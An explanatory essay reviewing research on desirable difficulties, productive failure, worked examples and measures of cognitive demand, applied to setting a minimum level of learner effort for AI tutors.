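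Bjork and Bjork consider the generation effect almost as general and as important for teaching as spacing. They say that a learner who looks up an answer, or is given it, loses "a powerful learning opportunity" if the learner could have produced it from existing knowledge and the cues available. A rule-writer can use that condition to decide which steps to protect. A pupil who knows how to subtract from both sides should do it without being shown, but there is no reason to protect a step that requires a method the pupil has never met and cannot work out.

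The closest comparison in mathematics is a 2018 study by Fazio, which Murray and colleagues describe. Some learners recalled and carried out a procedure, while others had a worked example to follow. The worked examples led to better scores on an immediate test, but recalling the procedure led to better retention on a delayed one. Murray and colleagues classify the study as retrieval practice, but it compares the same two options a tutor has when a pupil asks for the next step.

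An attempt can be useful even when it fails. Bjork and Bjork cite experiments in which people learned more from studying an answer if they first tried to guess it, even though the researchers had ensured the guesses would be wrong. A tutor can therefore ask a student to attempt a step before explaining it. However, participants were always shown the answer, so these experiments do not support a tutor that keeps withholding the explanation.

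### Effort that teaches nothing

Hard-to-read fonts are the best-known difficulty that helped learning less than psychologists expected. They reasoned that an awkward typeface, which they call disfluent, would slow readers down and make them think harder about the text. Some early experiments did find better memory for text in such fonts, but many later ones found no benefit. On the Bjorks' account, difficulties help when they set off the mental processes that build and retrieve knowledge. A reader can work hard to decipher letters without thinking any harder about what the words mean, which may explain why these later experiments found no benefit.

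Extra work on the right skill can be wasted too. In another experiment, Rohrer and Taylor gave 100 students either three or nine of the letter-ordering problems in one session. The six extra problems produced no measurable gain, with both groups scoring just under 70% a week later and just under 30% after four weeks. In the spacing experiment, by contrast, students doubled their four-week score without solving any extra problems. A rule based on problems attempted or minutes spent would therefore give credit for the six extra problems but not for better spacing.

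Harder forms of retrieval do not reliably teach more either. According to EdCentral's *The role of quizzing in learning*, Yang and colleagues found the largest effect for fill-in-the-blank quizzes (0.77 SD) and the smallest for free recall (0.24 SD), in which students write down what they remember without prompts. Free recall is usually the harder of the two. The figures come from different studies with different students and materials, so they don't prove that prompts help, but they don't support a rule of always choosing the harder question.

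### Learners mistake ease for learning

Several of the same experiments suggest that learners can't tell which difficulties are helping them, so a tutor can't find out simply by asking. Roediger and Karpicke had students rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in a week. Those who had only read it gave the highest average rating, 4.8, and those who had taken three recall tests gave the lowest, 4.0. A week later, the students who had only read the passage remembered the least, and those who had taken three tests remembered the most.

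People keep making this mistake even after seeing the results of both methods. In a 2008 experiment by Kornell and Bjork, people learned to recognise the styles of 12 painters from six paintings each. They identified new paintings better when they had seen the painters' work mixed together (interleaving), yet most said afterwards that seeing one painter at a time (blocking) had helped them more. In later research, the Bjorks and their colleagues warned people that blocking can feel deceptively easy, and told them that 90% of people learn better from interleaving. Bjork and Bjork report that most people still believed they were in the 10% who had learned better from blocking.

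Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which university students in active classes learned more than those in lectures but felt that they had learned less. The students took the effort of active learning as a sign that it was going badly, and a smooth lecture as a sign that they understood. Favero and colleagues argue that chatbots make this mistake more likely because their answers are quick, fluent and simple. That seems a reasonable inference, but their paper does not test it.

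Students who choose their own work tend to prioritise whatever is coming up soonest. Lindsey et al. (2014) describe study software that let students pick which chapter to practise. The students concentrated on the chapter for the next quiz, so earlier chapters got little of the spaced review that would have helped them remember. This was a sensible way to prepare for the quiz, and students can plan this way even if they understand how memory works. But a tutor that follows their choices will help them on the next test and leave them less prepared for later ones.

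All this is a reason not to let learners' satisfaction set the threshold. If a company lowers the demand whenever ratings drop, it will tend to remove retrieval practice and interleaving first, because those are what learners underrate. Letting learners turn the rule off, as ChatGPT's study mode does, has a similar weakness, because those who do may believe that the direct answer teaches more. A short message about the benefits of effort is unlikely to change their minds, since the Bjorks' warning had little effect.

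Low ratings don't show that teaching is good, because learners also dislike muddled explanations and problems that are far beyond them, and they are right to. Learners' feelings also matter because a tutor can't help someone who has left for a chatbot that demands less. Bjork and Bjork admit that they long ignored motivation and naively expected people to change their habits once they saw the evidence. Ratings can help a designer choose between ways of asking for the same thinking, such as a friendlier prompt or a shorter problem, but they are a poor guide to whether the tutor should ask for that thinking at all.

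### Single exchanges and schedules

Retrieval and generation happen within an exchange, so a rule for a conversational tutor can protect them directly. The rule can require the tutor to ask for an attempt before stating a step the learner could plausibly produce, and to count the attempt only if the answer isn't already on the screen. It can also forbid the tutor from naming the method when choosing the method is part of the exercise.

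Spacing depends on the schedule of practice, so a tutor cannot build it into a single reply. The same question might be nearly useless five minutes after the lesson and valuable three weeks later. An adaptive system can space practice through its outer loop, which picks the next task, if it records when the learner last practised each topic. A conversational tutor with no memory of earlier sessions cannot do this. A pupil who crams with such a tutor the night before an exam might do all the thinking in every exchange and still forget most of the material within a month. Interleaving also depends mostly on the schedule, which sets the order of tasks, so a platform needs a separate rule for scheduling.

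These findings also create a problem for rules that define demand by the complexity of thinking. Webb's scale puts recall on the bottom level, so a rule that banned everything on that level would ban recalling a fact after three weeks, which is one of the best-supported activities in this research. The rule would need an exception for recall from memory, or a measure that accounts for what the learner has recently seen.

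None of the experiments identifies an amount of difficulty below which learning fails. Most compare two ways of practising, and an effect size measures only how much better one did on average. Roediger and Karpicke included a group between their two extremes, which read the passage in three periods and took one recall test. That group remembered 56% after a week, against 40% with no tests and 61% with three. Most of the benefit came with the first test, and the difference between one test and three could be due to chance. But the group with one test also did more reading than the group with three, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more retrieval.

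Cepeda and colleagues came closest to measuring how the benefit of a difficulty changes with its amount. They tested 26 combinations of the gap between study sessions and the delay before the final test, and concluded that the best gap is "not some absolute quantity that can be recommended", because it changes with the date of the final test. Even for simple facts, a designer would have to know when learners will need them before setting a gap.

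## Deciding when struggle helps and when it does not

Retrieval practice, spacing and interleaving mostly ask learners to use something they have already studied. A tutor also has to decide what to do when a learner doesn't know how to solve a problem. Teachers call worthwhile effort on such a problem productive struggle. The usual definition, quoted at length in the blog post *Something fun for a change*, comes from James Hiebert and Douglas Grouws's 2007 review of research on mathematics teaching. By struggle they mean effort to make sense of mathematics and work out something that isn't obvious, on problems that are "within reach". They exclude needless frustration, problems that are nonsensical or far too hard, and the despair of students who understand almost nothing.

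A pupil who knows that subtraction undoes addition may be able to solve 3x + 5 = 20 for the first time, but one who doesn't know what x stands for can't.

Hiebert and Grouws recommend struggle for conceptual understanding, which they define as mental connections among facts, procedures and ideas. But they found that students learn to carry out procedures quickly and accurately when the teacher demonstrates, keeps up a quick pace and moves them on to plenty of error-free practice. They suggested that struggle might help with procedures too, but only as a plausible guess. Anyone setting a minimum demand therefore has to know whether an exercise is meant to build conceptual understanding or speed and accuracy with procedures.

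In *Beyond Growth Mindset*, Ermeling, Hiebert and Gallimore (2015) feared that struggle would become an end in itself in schools, as they say cooperative learning did in many classrooms. A minimum-demand rule runs the same risk if it rewards a tutor for keeping learners struggling, whether or not they make progress.

### Productive failure, step by step

Productive failure is a lesson design in which students attempt a problem before anyone teaches them the concept it requires. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, illustrate it with three footballers. Students see how many goals each player scored in each of 20 years and must invent a formula that shows who is most consistent. All three average 14 goals a year, with a best year of 19 and a worst of 9, so neither the average nor the range can distinguish them.

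Students first try ideas without hints. A common one is to add up the year-to-year changes. For the first player, the rises and falls cancel out to 0, as if he had scored the same number every year. Students can see from his results that this is wrong, so they get feedback without being told the answer. Some then try ignoring the minus signs.

Next, the teacher compares the students' methods with one another. Only then does the teacher explain the standard solution, the standard deviation:

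SD = √(sum of (goals − average)² / number of years).

Squaring the distances from the average stops the rises and falls from cancelling out. The formula gives about 2.6, 2.4 and 3.4 goals for the three players, so the second player is the most consistent. Students who have already seen a total cancel to zero have a reason to care why the formula squares the distances.

*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) tested the design with 74 boys in two ninth-grade classes at a school in Singapore. The same teacher gave each class four 55-minute lessons. One class spent the first two lessons inventing measures of consistency in groups of three. Each group produced about seven methods, but no group found the standard deviation. The other class learned the formula first, solved more practice problems and also had homework.

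On the final test, both classes averaged 8.7 out of 10 for calculating a standard deviation. The class that had struggled first did better at analysing data (7.4 against 6.0) and much better at explaining what was wrong with flawed methods (6.1 against 3.0). That last result is less impressive than it looks, because those students had spent two lessons producing flawed methods.

Two follow-up experiments tested this. In one, a class studied and ranked seven of the earlier students' methods, written out as clear examples, instead of inventing its own. It still scored lower on the questions about flawed methods than a class that had invented them (3.4 against 4.8), so seeing such methods doesn't account for the whole advantage. In the other, the teacher of the instruction-first class explained ten points that students tend to miss, such as why the distances must be positive. The gap on those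 questions shrank to 4.4 against 3.6, and the classes did about equally well on everything else, so the better explanation apparently gave students most of the benefit of struggling.

Each experiment compared only two classes, so differences between the classes could have affected any one result. However, *Productive Failure in Learning Math* reports a similar pattern in two randomised studies. Both orders led to good procedural knowledge, but attempting problems first led to better understanding and transfer.

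Hints during the first attempt don't seem to add much. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a study of 109 seventh-graders in three classes. One class attempted the problem alone, one attempted it with the teacher's questions and hints, and one had instruction first. The class that worked alone did best. In a similar comparison by Loibl and Rummel, students with hints produced better solutions but learned no more. A conversational tutor that answers every message with a guiding question may therefore be helping too early, at least when the aim is to prepare students for an explanation.

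But the explanation does have to come. A tutor that withholds hints and then never teaches the concept has copied only the failure.

### What the pooled evidence supports

Kapur and Roll summarise a meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur (2021) of 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Students who attempted problems before instruction scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual understanding and transfer than those taught first (margin of error 0.20 to 0.51). The two groups did practically the same on procedures.

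The advantage was up to 0.58 SD in studies that followed the productive-failure design closely. Features associated with larger effects included teaching that built on students' own attempts, group work, and evidence that students had produced several solutions. Fewer than half of the comparisons included teaching that built on students' attempts, which is also the hardest feature to reproduce in a chat where the tutor accepts one attempt and then recites a standard explanation.

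The effect also varied with age, and was slightly negative on average (−0.09 SD) for pupils in the second to fifth grades. Young children may have too little relevant knowledge, or may not be able to judge their own attempts. The studies of young children also followed the design less closely than many others did, so age may not fully explain the result.

Kapur developed productive failure and co-wrote the meta-analysis, so he can be expected to favor the method, but he and Roll recommend it for only three to five big ideas a semester and advise against using it in every lesson. They also say there is little evidence from outside science and mathematics. This advice supports having an AI tutor ask for a demanding first attempt when a student meets an important new concept, but not making every homework question a struggle.

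### The case for showing learners how

A worked example shows each step of a solution. Many experiments have found that novices learn more from studying worked examples, often with problems to solve in between, than from only solving problems. They also tend to need less time and effort.

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) made the best-known case for guidance in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. They argue that working memory can handle only a little new information at once, though the limit largely disappears for information a person already knows well. A novice searching for a solution has to remember the goal, try a step, judge whether it helped and keep track of what else to try, which leaves little capacity for noticing the general method. Novices who find the solution may still learn little, because they may not remember which steps led to it. Worked examples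 remove the search, so learners can attend to the steps and the reasons for them. Other objections to unguided problem-solving are that learners may absorb their own mistakes, get too little practice and become discouraged.

Kirschner and colleagues, as quoted by Kapur and Bielaczyc, conclude that people learning something new "should be explicitly shown what to do and how to do it". An experiment by Klahr and Nigam (2004) supports this. Children had to learn to design fair scientific tests, in which only one thing changes at a time. Those who were taught directly did better than those left to experiment alone, both at designing such tests and at judging other experiments.

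Kapur and Bielaczyc object that this compares teaching with no teaching, whereas productive failure includes the same instruction later. They also dispute that the footballer problem is entirely new to students, who already know about averages, graphs and differences. Because that knowledge is in long-term memory, using it puts less strain on working memory. Their argument is reasonable, but it makes success depend on what the student already knows, and a student who can't calculate an average lacks the knowledge needed to invent a solution.

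The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Sinha and Kapur's own analysis slightly favoured instruction first for general skills such as designing fair tests, possibly because a badly designed experiment still produces a result, so a child may never notice the problem. With the footballers, a child can tell that a method is wrong when it gives an absurd answer.

Advice about new concepts still conflicts. *Common Misconceptions* (Advocates for the Science of Math, 2021) recommends moving the struggle from the start of the teaching sequence to the end, so that students apply what they have learned to an unfamiliar problem. This is the safer choice for routine procedures, where attempting problems first has shown no advantage. For a central concept, the evidence supports having the student attempt a problem first if they have relevant knowledge and a good explanation will follow.

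A tutor can make a beginner think, without making them search for a whole solution, by showing an incorrect example and asking what went wrong. For instance, the example might subtract 5 from only one side of an equation. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) reports that such examples teach more when learners explain the error or read an explanation of it.

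### How many parts the learner must hold in mind

Element interactivity is the number of parts a learner must consider together. It is low for the symbols of the periodic table, which a learner can memorise one at a time. A car's hydraulic brakes have high interactivity, because a student can know the name of every part and still not understand how pressing the pedal stops the car. Interactivity also depends on the learner, so 3x = 9 has more elements for a novice than for someone who knows algebra.

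Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, use this idea to explain why desirable difficulties sometimes fail. They argue that if the material already strains working memory, making learners recall or generate it adds a burden they can't benefit from.

Psychologists have argued since 2015 over whether this applies to retrieval practice. Researchers who study cognitive load pointed to eight experiments with university students, vocational students and primary school pupils. Participants who studied worked examples and then practised solving problems did not do clearly better on later tests than those who studied more examples instead. In another pair of experiments, university students read about black holes and then either kept studying or filled in missing words. Filling in the words slowed forgetting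 when the sentences were in scrambled order, and so easier to treat as separate facts, but brought no benefit when they formed a connected text.

Memory researchers replied that these experiments were poor tests of retrieval. A student who solves a problem immediately after seeing a similar solution has little to remember, and supplying one missing word doesn't require connecting ideas. They also interpreted the pooled results of the worked-example experiments as a small advantage for retrieval practice, 0.19 SD, with a margin of error that barely included zero. In experiments they cited, students read texts either in order or scrambled and then answered questions that linked several ideas. A day later, retrieval practice had helped with both versions.

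They also complained that their opponents judged complexity by eye. The opponents had rated filling in a single word as complex and recalling a whole passage as simple, which looks backwards. In 2023, Chen, Paas and Sweller published a method of counting elements that partly answers the complaint, though someone still has to decide what counts as one element for a given learner.

The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that retrieval has no benefit for complex material, but it doesn't show that the benefit is as large as it is for simple facts. The recent review of school testing by Dietrichson and colleagues suggests that it is smaller. A tutor can apply both sides' findings by showing a beginner a complete example and later asking for the method and the reasons behind it.

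### Help that stops helping

Worked examples and other strong guidance become less useful as learners improve and can eventually get in the way, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that support which eases the load on a beginner can have negative consequences for someone who knows more. A pupil who solves equations fluently has to read each explained step and match it to a method they already know, which takes attention without teaching them anything.

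Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which drew 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned 0.505 SD more with high support than with low support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned 0.428 SD less.

A single minimum for everyone is hard to defend when the effects are this large and run in opposite directions. Making the tutor withhold worked steps helps the advanced student but deprives the beginner, while a minimum low enough for the beginner lets the advanced student get explanations that don't help. Scaffolding and fading avoid this problem by giving full support at first and removing it as the student improves. A tutor might begin with a complete solution, leave out the last step in the next example, then leave out more until the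 student solves the equation alone.

The meta-analysis doesn't specify when to remove each step. Prior knowledge and support both vary continuously, and no sharp line divides novices from experts. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools. Learning & the Brain advises teachers to begin a unit with questions that reveal roughly what students know. A tutor can do the same, provided it judges each topic separately, because a student may be an expert at solving linear equations and a beginner at graphing them.

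Productive failure is consistent with these results, even though it gives novices very little support at first, because it provides full support after a lesson or two and relies on students who are novices only in the new concept. Kapur reports that the design worked in three Singapore schools with high, medium and low mathematics results. The students differed much less in how many solutions they could invent than in their exam scores. General ability therefore looks like a poor guide to which students should attempt a problem before receiving support. The tutor needs to check whether the student has the particular knowledge that the problem draws on.

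### Struggle that goes nowhere

Some learners attempt a skill many times without mastering it, which researchers who study tutoring software call wheel-spinning. One common definition is ten problems without three correct answers in a row.

Suppose a pupil subtracts 5 from the left side of an equation but not the right. A tutor under a strict minimum asks what the pupil should do to both sides. The pupil, who doesn't understand why both sides matter, makes the same mistake on the next problem and gets the same question. Every exchange satisfies the rule because the pupil is doing all the work. Measuring only the learner's share of the work doesn't distinguish this from productive struggle.

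Changes in the learner's attempts are a better sign of whether struggle is helping. The groups in Singapore failed to find the standard deviation, but each tried about seven methods. In a later study of 133 students, those who produced more solutions also learned more from the lessons. Stronger students may have done both, so the result doesn't prove that variety causes learning. Still, a student who tries a new approach after each failure has more to gain from continuing than one who repeats the same error.

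Getting stuck can make an explanation more useful. In one line of research on college students working with tutors, students mostly learned a principle after getting stuck. When they hadn't got stuck, they rarely learned it, even if the tutor explained it. A short delay before helping can therefore be worthwhile, but the finding doesn't support a long one, since the students who learned got help once they were stuck.

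Being stuck can also discourage learners. On a common account of emotions in learning, confusion is useful if the learner resolves it. If it lasts too long, it turns into frustration, and a frustrated learner who sees no way forward tends to become bored and stop trying. Work that is too easy also causes boredom. A bored learner may therefore need either a harder task or an easier one, and a tutor that always responds to boredom with a harder task will sometimes make things worse.

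Struggle need not be unpleasant. In Kapur and Bielaczyc's first experiment, students rated their engagement on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.8 in both classes. But engaged students can still be frustrated, and these students were working in groups with a teacher who was going to explain the answer. Their ratings are weak evidence about how a child would feel struggling alone with a chatbot.

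Kapur and Roll suggest telling students that some frustration is normal and even a sign of learning. That is reassuring before a problem designed to be difficult for an hour, but it is probably false for a pupil who has made the same mistake ten times. The tutor should then explain the missing idea or go back to an easier problem, and a minimum-demand rule has to allow this.

### Judging struggle outside an experiment

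The assistance dilemma is the problem of deciding how much help to give a student, and when. Kulesa, Mission and colleagues (2025) hope that AI can manage it for each student. Their report from the education organisation Bellwether, *Productive Struggle*, gives two imagined examples, a "study buddy" that schedules reviews as a student starts to forget and a platform that introduces a simulation when attention fades. They also warn that a tool that gives answers immediately can remove the thinking that learning requires. They think AI's effect on learning depends largely on how well it can "turn the dial" of productive struggle up or down.

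In a critical review for *NEPC Review*, published by the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, Philip (2025) objects that Bellwether's report never clearly defines learning. The studies it cites measure different things, and some look only at immediate performance. He also says the report assumes that a student's zone of productive struggle is easy to identify. That assumption is safer in an experiment with one student at a time than in a classroom, where struggle depends on classmates, the teacher and who feels entitled to speak. He also faults the report for giving too little attention to privacy and serious harm from chatbots, and for not recommending ways to reduce such harms.

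His complaint about definitions matters most for a minimum-demand rule. A higher minimum could improve students' understanding without improving their skill with procedures, as productive failure does, so a rule-writer who says only that struggle improves "learning" hasn't said what to test. The complaint about individualism is a little harsh, because Kulesa and colleagues do say the right amount of ease may depend on relationships and on whether students feel safe. It also applies less to a private tutoring session than to a class. But a chatbot may have only a few typed words to judge from, and "I don't get it" could come from a student who is one step from the answer or from one who has been lost for days.

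Human teachers also misjudge when struggle helps. Warshauer, who studied struggle in middle-school lessons on proportional reasoning, notes that a teacher's guidance can either support students' efforts or undermine them. But a teacher can at least see a student's face and notebook. An AI tutor without that information should ask the student to show some work before deciding whether to withhold help.

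### Conditions for raising the minimum

The table gives the likely effect of raising the minimum in common situations. No experiment has tested these situations by changing only an AI tutor's minimum, so the entries are judgements based on the evidence on teaching. They assume the learner keeps using the tutor.

| Learner and task | Likely effect of a higher minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learner knows the method but asks the tutor to carry it out | Help | The learner can do the step and needs the practice |
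| Advanced learner receives detailed worked steps | Help | Strong support tends to hold back people who know the topic well |
| Learner in secondary school or older meets a central concept in science or mathematics, has relevant knowledge, and will get a full explanation afterwards | Help understanding, do nothing for procedures | Attempts prepare learners for the explanation |
| Primary school pupil meets a new concept | Do nothing, or harm slightly | Attempting problems first has shown no average benefit at this age |
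| Beginner faces a new procedure with many connected parts | Harm | Searching for a method uses the working memory needed to learn it |
| Learner solves a near-copy of an example still on the screen | Do nothing if the rule only adds more copies | The learner has little to recall |
| Learner returns to a familiar method after several days | Help, if the learner can still recall enough to start | Recall after some forgetting strengthens memory |
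| Learner repeats the same error over many problems | Harm | More attempts won't supply the missing idea |
| Learner is held up by unclear wording or tedious arithmetic that the exercise isn't meant to teach | Do nothing, or harm | The extra effort goes into something other than the skill |

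## Measuring cognitive demand

A rule that sets a higher demand for one learner than for another needs a way to measure how much thinking an exchange required. Nobody can observe thinking directly, so the rule has to use a proxy. This could be a rating of the task as written, the tutor's move, or the learner's visible behavior, or it could be the learner's effort or chance of success.

These measures can disagree about the same exchange. Suppose a tutor sets 3x + 5 = 20, writes out 3x = 15, and asks the pupil for x. The pupil correctly answers 5. The task as written takes two steps, but the tutor did the first, so the pupil only had to divide. A pupil who finds division hard may still report a lot of effort. This exchange would pass a rule that rated only the printed task, but would probably fail one that rated the tutor's move.

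### The task as written

Many teachers sort tasks with Bloom's taxonomy, which dates from 1956. *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy* (Kumar, Gulwani and Singh, 2025) still uses the original categories: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. The 2001 revision turned these into verbs and put creating at the top: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. A pupil applies a method by solving 3x + 5 = 20 as the teacher showed, analyses by finding the mistake in someone else's working, and creates by inventing a story problem that fits the equation.

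The lower levels, remembering and understanding, still matter. Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* treats them as the basis for success in every subject, and a rule that protected only the upper levels would not protect them.

The taxonomy's verbs make it easy to misuse. An exercise that tells pupils to "evaluate" 8x + 15 when x is 10 uses the name of a high level but requires only substitution. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* that the right level also depends on the class. Explaining why you can subtract 5 from both sides of an equation takes understanding, but if the teacher has already dictated the explanation, pupils only need to recall it.

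Webb's Depth of Knowledge scale rates the thinking a whole task requires, whatever verb introduces it. Level 1 covers recall and routine procedures. Level 2 requires the learner to make some decisions about how to proceed. Level 3 requires reasoning and evidence, and level 4 requires an investigation over a longer period. Hardly any single exchange with a tutor could reach level 4.

Mary Kay Stein and Margaret Smith's Task Analysis Guide (1998) divides mathematical tasks into four levels of cognitive demand, two low and two high. *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels with four tasks that use almost the same numbers.

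| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| Memorisation (low) | Say whether 4/100 is less than 4/96 |
| Procedures without connections (low) | Solve 4/96 = x/6000 using cross products |
| Procedures with connections (high) | A sample of 96 light bulbs has 4 defective ones. Set up a proportion to find the number in a batch of 6,000, then check whether under 4% are defective |
| Doing mathematics (high) | Solve the same light-bulb problem with no method suggested, and explain the decision in writing and equations |

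The answer to both light-bulb tasks is 250 bulbs, or about 4.2%, which is too many. In the third task, pupils follow a suggested method but have to connect it to what the numbers mean. In the fourth, they have to find a method and keep track of whether it is working. A tutor that sets the fourth task and then says "set up a proportion" lowers the task's demand by roughly one level.

### Demand as set and demand as carried out

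Human teachers often lower demand in this way too. In *Building Student Capacity for Mathematical Thinking and Reasoning*, Stein, Grover and Henningsen (1996) studied 144 tasks from mathematics lessons in four American middle schools. The schools served poor communities and belonged to a project that helped teachers set more demanding work. Coders used observers' detailed accounts of the lessons to rate each task twice, once as the teacher set it up and once as most pupils carried it out.

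Teachers set up 106 of the 144 tasks (74%) at one of the two high levels, but pupils carried out only 45 of those (42%) at a high level. Of the tasks set up as routine procedures, 96% stayed at that level, compared with only 38% of the "doing mathematics" tasks. Demand rose in only two tasks.

Tasks lost their demand in several ways. Of those meant to connect a procedure with its meaning, 53% turned into the bare procedure. Of the "doing mathematics" tasks, 14% also became bare procedure, and in 17% pupils did little or no mathematics. Most of another 26% turned into what Stein and colleagues call unsystematic exploration, in which motivated pupils discussed the problem but missed the mathematical point. This last kind of decline would be hard to detect with a rule, because the pupils were busy and the teacher hadn't given anything away.

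Coders also noted likely causes for each decline. The most common, in 64% of cases, was that the task lost its challenge because pupils pressed the teacher for steps or the teacher took over the hard part. In 61%, the task didn't suit the pupils, who lacked the interest or prior knowledge for it. A minimum-demand rule addresses only the first of these causes. Pupils often still got help in the tasks that kept their demand. Coders saw the teacher or a capable pupil demonstrate good work in 71% of these tasks and give support that left the challenge intact in 58%.

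Classes kept the visible features of the tasks more often than the thinking the tasks required. In 74% of the tasks where teachers asked for explanations, most pupils gave mathematical ones. In 88% of the tasks that called for several representations, such as a diagram and an equation, pupils used more than one. A rule that checked only for these features could therefore pass many exchanges in which demand had fallen.

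The 42% is approximate because coders had to infer pupils' thinking from written accounts. When two coders rated the same task, they agreed on 79% of decisions on average, ranging from 53% to 100%. But coding mistakes alone would probably have produced more than two rises in demand.

### The tutor's move

A takeover is easiest to catch in the tutor's messages, because software can check each one before the learner sees it. With a conversational tutor, the software has to classify each new message, for example as a question, a hint or an explanation.

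These labels are only a rough guide to demand. "What would get rid of the 5?" makes a beginner think about inverse operations, but a pupil who has just read "subtract 5 from both sides" only has to repeat it. An explanation can still leave the pupil plenty to work out if they then have to use it on a different problem. A rater should therefore ask which steps remain for the pupil after the message, given everything the tutor has already said.

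### What the learner visibly does

The psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues developed ICAP, a framework that sorts learning activities into four modes: passive, active, constructive and interactive. A student who only reads a text is passive, one who underlines passages is active, one who explains the text to themselves is constructive, and one who discusses it with a partner is interactive. *Putting ICAP to the test* classes watching a video as passive and pausing or rewinding it as active. Chi's group predicts that students learn more in each successive mode, from passive to interactive.

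Chi and Boucher (2023), in *Applying the ICAP Framework to Improve Classroom Learning*, accept that thinking is invisible, so they use students' actions and products, such as notes or questions, as a guide to it. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026) adapts ICAP's four modes to conversations with AI and relies mainly on the student's own messages. It classes a student who types only "ok" as passive, one who works on an equation without explaining any thinking as active, and one who gives a reason that the tutor hasn't supplied as constructive. The interactive mode requires the student and the AI to build an understanding together over several turns.

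Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2023), in *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, object that visible behaviour is an unreliable sign of thinking. A student watching a video for a key event may be thinking hard but looks the same as one who is daydreaming. A student who copies examples from the board counts as active under ICAP but may learn less than one who just listens to the teacher explain why the examples matter.

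Chi had already conceded that the match between behaviour and thinking "cannot be perfectly accurate 100% of the time", and suggested comparing students' output with the teaching materials when more precision is needed. Thurn and colleagues respond that researchers often skip this step, and that work produced while learning isn't designed to reveal what a student understands. They recommend regular short assessments designed for that purpose. An AI tutor can make Chi's comparison more easily than a classroom observer can, because it has a record of its own words and the pupil's and can compare them every time. This exposes copying, but it can't show that a pupil who types only "ok" has thought hard.

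Their second objection is to the ranking of the modes, and it matters more for setting a minimum. They argue that the best mode depends on the learner, the material and the timing. They also find weaknesses in the two studies that ICAP's proponents present as its strongest tests. In one, with 42 engineering students, the interactive and constructive modes gave nearly the same results. In the other, with 120 undergraduates, the passive group had to read a text aloud, which kept them from going back over difficult passages and may have made the other modes look better. *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure* also found no clear advantage for interactive work. Thurn and colleagues also cite a series of studies in which sixth-graders learned more algebra from direct instruction than from carefully designed materials that had them work things out for themselves.

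ICAP can help describe what a learner did, but a rule shouldn't require constructive replies from everyone. Studying a worked example or recalling a formula can be useful even if the learner doesn't give a constructive reply.

### Effort and the chance of success

A tutor can also ask learners how hard they worked. The NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire, has separate questions for mental demand, effort and frustration. Faraji and colleagues used these three with 50 people who had tried software for sorting exam questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 2.32 for mental demand, 2.46 for effort and 1.68 for frustration. Low scores are desirable for office software, but from a pupil they might mean that the tutor explained clearly, that the problem was too easy, or that the tutor gave away the answer.

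High effort ratings are also ambiguous. A pupil who rates effort at 5 may have been reasoning about the equation, rereading a muddled explanation or working late at night. Planning and checking one's own work also takes effort, but this metacognitive demand is distinct from load. A separate question about frustration helps a little, but good problems can be frustrating and pointless ones may not be. Pupils also use the scale differently, so one pupil's 4 may be another's 2. Changes in the same pupil's ratings are more informative than comparisons between pupils, though they still don't show what the effort went into.

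A system that keeps a mastery estimate can calculate the pupil's chance of success instead. With the figures from the earlier example (a 0.4 chance of knowing the step, and success rates of 90% for pupils who know it and 20% for those who don't), the chance of a correct answer without help is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

If the tutor displays a step, the pupil's chance of getting it right rises to nearly 1, because the pupil can copy it. The size of that rise roughly measures how much the help contributed. It can't distinguish a hint that prompted the pupil to think from an answer that the pupil copied, since both make success more likely.

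The chance of success also measures difficulty rather than demand. *RouterArena* (2025), a test of systems that choose which language model should answer a question, treats the two separately. It uses Bloom's levels to classify the kind of thinking a question requires and defines difficulty by how accurately 42 language models answer.

### How well language models rate demand

Conversational tutors produce far too many messages for people to rate, so a rule will usually rely on a language model. Researchers test these automatic raters against human ones. Simple percentages can flatter a rater when one label is very common, so many studies report kappa, which corrects for chance:

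kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters agree on 80% of messages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

For written tasks, Fox and colleagues gave 11 AI tools the Task Analysis Guide and 12 mathematics tasks that experts had already rated. The tools chose the right level 62% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. DeepSeek did best, at 83%. The tools recognised every example of procedures without connections but only 27% of the "doing mathematics" tasks, and rated the rest one level too low. One of these tasks asked pupils to find and explain an equation for the price of T-shirts, given a set-up fee of $15 and $8 per shirt. Ten of the 11 tools underrated it, often because the clear prices seemed to make the solution method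 predictable.

More encouragingly for a minimum-demand rule, the tools confused high demand with low demand only six times, in about 5% of their ratings. A rule with its threshold between those two halves of the scale could tolerate most of their other mistakes. Two of the six errors, both on the comparison of 4/100 with 4/96, may not be clear errors. The experts had labelled this task memorisation. According to the Guide, no procedure can solve a memorisation task in the time available, yet Fox and colleagues accept that a routine method would solve this one. They also had no figures for how often experts agree on these tasks.

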